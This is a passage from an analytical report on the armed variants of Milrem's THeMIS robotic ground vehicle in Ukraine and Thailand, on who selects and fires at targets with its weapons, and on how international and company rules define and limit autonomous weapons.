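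Clayton also said that Milrem intended to have 200 vehicles in Ukraine by the end of 2025, but it fell well short. Kemp later reported that 70 had arrived and that the company expected the total to reach 150 by the end of 2026. Only two of the 70 were believed to be out of service, one of them destroyed by a small attack drone. That is a low number for a war in which drones routinely attack vehicles near the front, so either most THeMIS vehicles work some way behind the line or the count is incomplete.

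No published account seems to describe an armed THeMIS firing at Russian forces, though some reports can give that impression. For example, dev.ua wrote that the THeMIS was the first UGV of its class to perform "combat missions" for Ukraine, but the term can include carrying ammunition or rescuing the wounded under fire. In the same article, dev.ua reported that the Buria had been in service with military units since January 2025. This refers to the weapon station itself, which soldiers can also use on a tripod, not to a THeMIS armed with it.

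The best evidence that an armed THeMIS has reached a Ukrainian unit is a video that the 60th Separate Mechanised Brigade posted on Facebook in June 2026. It shows a robotic anti-aircraft gun practising against an aerial target. The brigade did not name the vehicle, but Milrem's logo appears several times, according to Auto24's *Роботы выходят на дежурство в ПВО* (2026). Auto24 thought the video was filmed at a training ground or elsewhere behind the front, because nobody in it was in a hurry. It described the system as able to detect, track and destroy targets automatically, but did not report how many it had hit or how often it had failed.

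Ukrainian units do publicise their successes with armed ground robots in combat. In summer 2025 a Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Drones overhead found the enemy and passed targets to the robot's remote operator. That August the 93rd Mechanised Brigade reported that its robots had fired machine guns at Russian troops from close range near Pokrovsk, according to Euromaidan Press' *Robot counterattack! Ukraine rolls gun-'bots into brutal Pokrovsk battle* (2025). Those robots were wheeled vehicles, not the THeMIS. Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality* (November 2026) credits the war with moving armed UGVs from exhibitions to the battlefield, but the clearest cases involve robots from makers other than Milrem.

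Price may be part of the reason. Small Wars Journal puts the cost of a robot like the Droid at $10,000 to $30,000, while a Thai version of the THeMIS with a 30 mm cannon costs 60 to 70 million baht, or about $2 million. A THeMIS with a grenade launcher should cost much less, but a commander would probably still rather risk a Droid at a contested crossroads.

In June 2026 Milrem and the Dutch firm VDL Defentec opened an assembly line in Born, in the Netherlands, and finished the first of more than 100 THeMIS vehicles that the Dutch government has pledged to Ukraine. Sprenger (2026), in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, lists weapon-carrying versions when describing the THeMIS in general, but does not say that any of the Dutch vehicles will be armed. Auto24 wrote that the line would build several versions. Since Milrem mostly sends Ukraine the basic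 model, most of the Dutch vehicles will probably leave the factory without weapons.

### Thailand

Thailand's state-run Defence Technology Institute developed the D-Iron, a THeMIS with an EOS weapon station, a 30 mm cannon and 150 rounds. One person drives it and another fires. An institute official told Grevatt (2023) that it had passed a series of army trials in Saraburi province that August. Defence Connect's *D-Iron RCV in trials with Royal Thai Army* reported that it also fired by day and by night for a defence ministry committee that evaluates weapons. An army committee is a tougher judge than a manufacturer, but the D-Iron's own developer announced the pass.

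In November 2025 Miles Chambers, a senior vice-president at EDGE, said the Thai army's trials of the THeMIS now included "active deployment" (Grevatt, *Defense & Security 2025*, 2025). He did not say where or with which weapon. Two days later the institute's chairman, General Naphon Sangsomwong, said a tactical robot with a gun had gone to the Suranaree Command, part of the army region that covers much of the Cambodian border. The Nation's *Thailand's army receives advanced DTI-1G guided rocket system for long-range precision strikes* (2025) did not name the robot, though the D-Iron fits the description. The general said the robot was meant to replace human patrols and that the army was still deciding whether it needed the technology.

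On 1 January 2026, the Thai newspaper Thairath Online reported in *Thai-Made D-Iron RCV Destroys Bunker* that the D-Iron had entered combat against Cambodia. The article gives no date, place, unit or witness for the fight and consists mostly of technical data. According to Militarnyi's *Thai Military Receives RCVs with 30mm Cannon Based on Estonian THeMIS Platforms*, a video of Thai soldiers with the D-Iron in a forest probably shows training. An armed THeMIS may well have been near the border during the 2025 conflict, but it is unconfirmed whether it fired at anyone.

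### What the firings leave untested

The firings show that the basic combination of weapon and robot works. Weapons from several makers, from a 7.62 mm machine gun to a 40 mm grenade launcher, have fired from a THeMIS under remote control, and the heavier Type-X has fired from a full-size 30 mm turret. There is still no report of an MBDA missile fired from a THeMIS. The companies would probably not have kept inviting soldiers and customers to watch if the mounts had been badly unstable or the controls had not worked.

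Firing-range tests don't show how well a gunner can identify targets, because the organisers put up the targets and keep everyone else away. The gunner never has to decide whether a figure on the screen is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. Spring Storm was closer to a test of this because it included fighting in towns, but Rovery's account does not mention civilians or mistaken identifications. The Droid's operator needed drones overhead to find the enemy, which suggests that cameras a metre or two above the ground miss a lot. Drones can help the gunner find people, but they may not make it clearer who those people are.

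The control link is just as poorly documented. None of the published accounts of armed trials describes what happened to the gun when someone jammed or cut the link. Thairath gives the D-Iron a radio range of 2,000 metres in the open but only 1,200 metres in more difficult terrain, and jamming could reduce it further. Milrem has been testing Starlink satellite links to extend the range of the cargo version of the THeMIS, and dev.ua reported that operators could then control a vehicle at the front from an office in Kyiv. A brief loss of signal may only delay a load of supplies, but during an engagement it could leave the gunner without a view of the target.

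## Who selects the target and who fires

Milrem says people always control the weapons on its vehicles. Its firmest commitment is in its *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions*, which bars the company from developing any system that can fire a weapon without "Meaningful Human Control". Milrem requires the same commitment from its staff, partners and clients.

The policy is undated, but it cannot be older than 2018, when the European Commission set up the expert group on AI that Milrem credits with influencing it. The policy was still on Milrem's website in May 2024, more than a year after EDGE bought a majority stake in the company. It is unconfirmed whether the policy still applies in late 2026.

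The policy contains no means of enforcement. In it, Milrem does not define meaningful human control, name anyone to check designs, or state what happens to a client who breaks the commitment. Once an army owns the vehicle, Milrem probably has little control over how soldiers use it.

QinetiQ, whose American arm supplied the control system for the first THeMIS with a Protector, has a very similar rule. According to *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), the company told the Dutch peace organisation PAX that it prohibited any system capable of firing "without human intervention". That is easier to check than Milrem's version, because it only requires establishing whether a person intervened, not judging whether their control was meaningful.

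Milrem's other statements have become narrower over time. In 2019 a spokesperson told PAX that the company was developing autonomy only for mobility and that autonomous targeting was "simply not possible". Väärsi told Mönch, a defence publisher, much the same in 2022. But when Milrem Robotics (2023) announced the THeMIS with Leonardo's HITROLE Light station, it advertised AI functions that help acquire, recognise, prioritise and track targets. Milrem still promised that a human operator would always engage the target. The AI probably belongs to Leonardo's station, so Milrem's claim about its own software may have remained true, though whose software it is makes little difference to the soldier operating it.

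### How PAX rated the companies

PAX asked 50 arms companies about their position on lethal autonomous weapons. Eleven responded, and eight of them answered the questions. Slijper rated four companies as "best practice": Milrem, QinetiQ, Leonardo and the French vehicle maker Arquus. PAX campaigns against these weapons and had no reason to flatter Milrem, but the rating rewarded companies for explaining how they kept humans in control, and PAX did not inspect their products. Slijper also warned that companies had started adding phrases such as "human in the loop" to their product descriptions as the public debate grew.

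Slijper recorded no policy or statement from Kongsberg. He discussed its naval missile, which is not a weapon for Milrem's vehicles. Citing the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, he wrote that operators give the missile an area in which to find targets of a set type. Kongsberg replied that the missile had almost no chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake.

Slijper listed the Brimstone missile as an example of an autonomous system under each of MBDA's owners, Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, and did not rate MBDA separately. Airbus gave no statement. BAE supported "human input over the use of force", which Slijper considered weaker than control. Leonardo accepted both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, so its general position is looser than what Milrem promises for Leonardo's weapon station.

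### Four weapons compared

The four weapons below divide the work between person and machine differently. The Brimstone column covers only the missile's radar mode.

| Step | Machine gun with target lock | MMP | Brimstone, radar mode | Counter-drone gun with radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, on camera | Person, on camera or with a drone's help | Person sets a search area, missile finds vehicles in it | Radar |
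| Identify | Person | Person | Missile, from its radar images | Person on camera, perhaps with software |
| Aim and track | Person aims, station keeps the lock | Seeker, after the person has locked it on | Missile | Mostly the station |
| Authorise and fire | Person | Person | Person, possibly before the missile has found a target | Person or machine, depending on the design |
| After firing | No further control | Missile homes by itself, or the gunner controls it by video | Missile chooses a vehicle and homes in | No further control over rounds in flight |

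The machine gun's lock could slip to another person if two people crossed paths, so the operator has to keep watching until the shot.

The MMP missile can give the gunner more control after launch than a bullet does. According to the 2019 release by MBDA and Milrem Robotics, its two-way data link sends live video from the missile's nose, which the gunner can use to attack a target hidden from the launcher. The companies said this reduced the risk of collateral damage. On a THeMIS, however, the video would have to travel from the missile to the vehicle and then to the remote gunner, so either of two links could fail.

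With Brimstone, a person can fire before anyone has picked out the exact target. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* lists three modes. In the first, the missile homes in on a laser spot, so whoever aims the laser chooses the target. The second combines laser and radar, and the radar can take over once the missile has identified the object the laser is marking. The third, which MBDA calls fire-and-forget, uses no laser and allows several missiles to attack several targets at once.

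In the third mode, the missile's radar detects and classifies targets in real time, according to a briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006), an American industry group. The briefing listed settings that users would later be able to enter by hand, including the target's position, where the search should start and stop, and when the missile should destroy itself. The American think tank CSIS describes the same process as a search of a pre-programmed "kill box", in which algorithms examine the radar images for vehicles. The missile selects which vehicle to hit within the search area a person has set.

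Those accounts concern missiles launched from aircraft, but some ground launchers also have the mode. Supacat's *HMT Common Base Platform with mission module Brimstone* (2024) describes a truck-mounted launcher with all three modes, with radar-only salvos for use against areas and columns. MBDA said the THeMIS version could also home by radar, so it would probably have had the same option.

This exposes a gap in Milrem's policy, which is about firing. A soldier who launches a Brimstone into a search area has fired it but may not know which vehicle it will hit. PAX seems not to have connected Brimstone's ability to find targets with its planned use on the THeMIS. An article promoting PAX's report, Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), used Brimstone as an example of a weapon that can find its own targets, though it accepted that such weapons were then under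 human control. The report mentioned the plan to put six Brimstones on a THeMIS, yet gave Milrem its best rating.

### Guns against drones

It is unclear who fires the Slinger, the EOS counter-drone gun that Milrem showed on a THeMIS in 2026. A person would have little time to decide, because a drone flying at 180 km/h covers the last 1,000 metres, roughly the gun's effective range, in 20 seconds. A radar that detected the drone at 10 km would give the gunner more than three minutes, but hills and trees would often shorten the warning for a vehicle as low as the THeMIS. An attack by several drones at once would leave less time for each.

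Felstead (2026), in *Kongsberg proliferates C-UAS capabilities with RWS upgrades*, reported that Kongsberg wants to upgrade the roughly 17,000 Protector weapon stations it has supplied to the US Army over 20 years. The counter-drone upgrade adds a radar, typically one that can track targets beyond 10 km, and replaces analogue parts so that later improvements can be made in software. In a test earlier in 2026, a station on an Abrams tank hit a drone with a 7.62 mm machine gun.

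Ukraine has used upgraded Protectors for more than two years. The first ten stations, already over 15 years old, were on armoured vehicles donated by Norway. Kongsberg's Martin Rold Hansen told Felstead that the project took about six months and that the guns had since shot down Shahed attack drones and cruise missiles. The vehicles work in networked groups of two or three. Hansen did not make clear whether a gunner has to approve each burst.

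The upgrades also show that a weapon station's role can change long after an army buys it. A gun that relied on a person watching a screen can get a radar and new software but look much the same from outside. Milrem sells the THeMIS with Protector stations, so any promise about who controls the gun needs checking again after each upgrade.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The main humanitarian definition of an autonomous weapon comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of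 a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. A weapon is not autonomous merely because it drives itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

The US definition is very similar. It comes from a 2012 Department of Defense directive, quoted in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023), and the department kept its core when it reissued the directive in 2023. The definition explicitly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if the weapons can otherwise select and engage targets by themselves. But the directive treats homing missiles as only semi-autonomous when an operator has selected the targets and the missiles are unlikely to find anything else.

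Neither definition covers the machine gun with target lock, because the operator chooses the target. They also don't cover the MMP when the gunner locks it onto a target before launch or guides it by video.

Brimstone is harder to classify. In laser mode, it falls outside both definitions. In radar mode, whether they cover it depends on what the commander knows. A commander who fires just after a drone has filmed four tanks in an empty field can reasonably claim to have selected those tanks. But if the missile is searching a road where the commander only expects tanks, the missile selects the target and both definitions should cover it.

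A counter-drone gun also falls under both definitions if it can fire by itself, even with a gunner supervising. The ICRC cites close-in guns that shoot down missiles as an existing example. In describing a video, the car website Auto24 said that the Ukrainian anti-aircraft robot with Milrem's logo works automatically. This is weak evidence, but if it is right and no gunner has to approve the shots, the robot is an autonomous weapon, contrary to Väärsi's assurance that weapons would stay fully under human control.

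European funding rules are much narrower. Idarand quotes the regulation behind the European Defence Fund, which paid for most of the work that put MBDA's Akeron LP on the Type-X. The Fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice and engagement of targets in strikes on people. This rule would probably exclude none of the four weapons. A person chooses the targets for the machine gun and the MMP, and the counter-drone gun is for shooting at machines. A Brimstone strike on a tank would kill its crew, but the missile's laser mode makes human control possible. The rule also covers only what the Fund pays for, and MBDA itself financed the Brimstone launcher for the THeMIS.

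Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions could apply to all four, because it does not depend on any definition of autonomy. A state that is party to the protocol must determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon it develops or buys. The duty falls on the state, not Milrem. Idarand notes that there are no international standards for these reviews and that some countries may be unable to afford them. A state might also decide that a familiar gun on a new vehicle, or an old weapon station with new software, is not a new weapon.

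### Where human control could fail

Control of an armed THeMIS is divided among Milrem, the weapon's supplier and the army that uses the vehicle. Buyers can make a single company responsible for installation, as when Estonia and the Netherlands jointly ordered seven THeMIS vehicles in 2020 and Milrem agreed to install all the other firms' equipment, including weapons. The Estonian Defence Forces (EDF) wrote in their annual report that the weapons on the Dutch vehicles were, "of course, under human control".

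Milrem also told PAX that it chose only partners who shared its values, although Kongsberg, one of its main partners, had not given PAX a position to compare with Milrem's. The ICRC puts the legal duty on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, however many companies built the weapon. But a commander can only judge a weapon properly if its makers explain how it behaves.

An enemy who jams the radio link can stop every gun that needs an operator's permission to fire, which gives armies a reason to drop that requirement. Slijper lists the ability to work where remote control is impossible among the attractions of autonomous weapons. A safer response is to control the vehicle by cable, and MBDA and Milrem proposed this as well as radio for their anti-tank THeMIS. A vehicle that loses contact could also drive itself back without firing. But a cable restricts movement and a retreating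 robot leaves a gap in the line, so the military case for letting it fire will remain.

A person may also stay in the loop but merely approve what the software proposes. This is a risk with the HITROLE, whose AI helps to prioritise targets. At an Estonian defence conference, Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, described people who are formally part of the decision but have no time to intervene. TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* (2026) quotes him as saying that the options are then to keep continuous control or largely let go of it. Peter Bovet Emanuel of the Swedish Defence University argued that armies must deliberately slow their decisions at some point. He also thought AI could sometimes be more neutral than a soldier because it does not seek revenge. This is a fair point, but the absence of anger would not protect a civilian whom the software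 has misidentified.

Milrem's latest plans could make this worse if a few operators had to watch many robots, because each decision would get less attention. Shephard Media's *Milrem Robotics puts forward multi-layered defence concept for NATO’s eastern flank* (2026) describes a zone from Finland to Poland where robots would detect, contain and neutralise threats before they reached troops. Gadget Review's *Estonia’s Milrem Robotics Wants Robots to Guard NATO’s 2,150-Mile Eastern Front* (2026) gives the frontier's length as roughly 3,500 km.

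PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* argues that decision-support software makes meaningful human control impossible. That seems too sweeping, since an operator watching a quiet road through a parked THeMIS's cameras may have several minutes to check a suggestion. The concern is more serious in a fast attack, when there is less time to check. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that only advises a person, so the rules the ICRC proposes for those weapons would not cover the HITROLE's AI.

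Outsiders can rarely tell afterwards which mode a weapon was in, because a destroyed tank looks the same whether a person or a Brimstone selected it. Idarand adds that manufacturers tend to exaggerate autonomous features, so their brochures are a poor guide. The weapon's own records might show which mode was used, but the army would hold them and has little reason to publish them. Idarand argues against a binding treaty because compliance would be hard to verify. That difficulty is at least as strong an argument against relying on voluntary codes or company policies, which are no easier to check.

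### New rules or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty because the laws of war require human judgement about each attack, and the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. A commander would have to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its operating area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict limits. A tank is a military target by its nature, but a person may be a civilian or may surrender between the weapon's activation and its strike.

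The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area and duration, and allow them only where there are no civilians. Under these rules, an army could still fire a Brimstone at tanks in an empty field, but could not send it to search a road that civilians were using. A machine gun that chose human targets by itself would be illegal. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

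Idarand, a former Estonian diplomat writing in his own name, reported in February 2023 that Estonia considered existing law comprehensive enough. Estonia argued that this law already guides states on cyber operations, which did not exist when states wrote it. Idarand added that states had not agreed on a definition and that a treaty was politically unrealistic. He preferred better Article 36 reviews and non-binding codes of conduct, and feared that strict rules would give less responsible adversaries an advantage. He also acknowledged Estonia's commercial interest, since regulation would affect its many military robotics companies.

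Besides seeking looser rules, Estonia had proposed that the UN talks also consider AI that supplies the target information people use to make decisions. That would cover software like the HITROLE's, which the ICRC leaves out.

Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarises a discussion in which the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter backed the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for binding rules. Benjamin Tallis of the German arms company Helsing replied that autonomous weapons were an evolution of existing military command and control. The ICRC was still calling for a treaty in its March 2026 update.

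Germany has since moved towards fewer restrictions. In December 2021 it was one of sixteen states that accused others of abusing the consensus rule in the UN talks. Eckert's *Autonome Waffen* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the German government considered the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and was pressing for more international leeway. If that view prevails, Milrem's policy could be stricter than the law that binds some of its customers. The company would then be free to relax its policy, and PAX and Privacy International report that other companies have already abandoned their own red lines.
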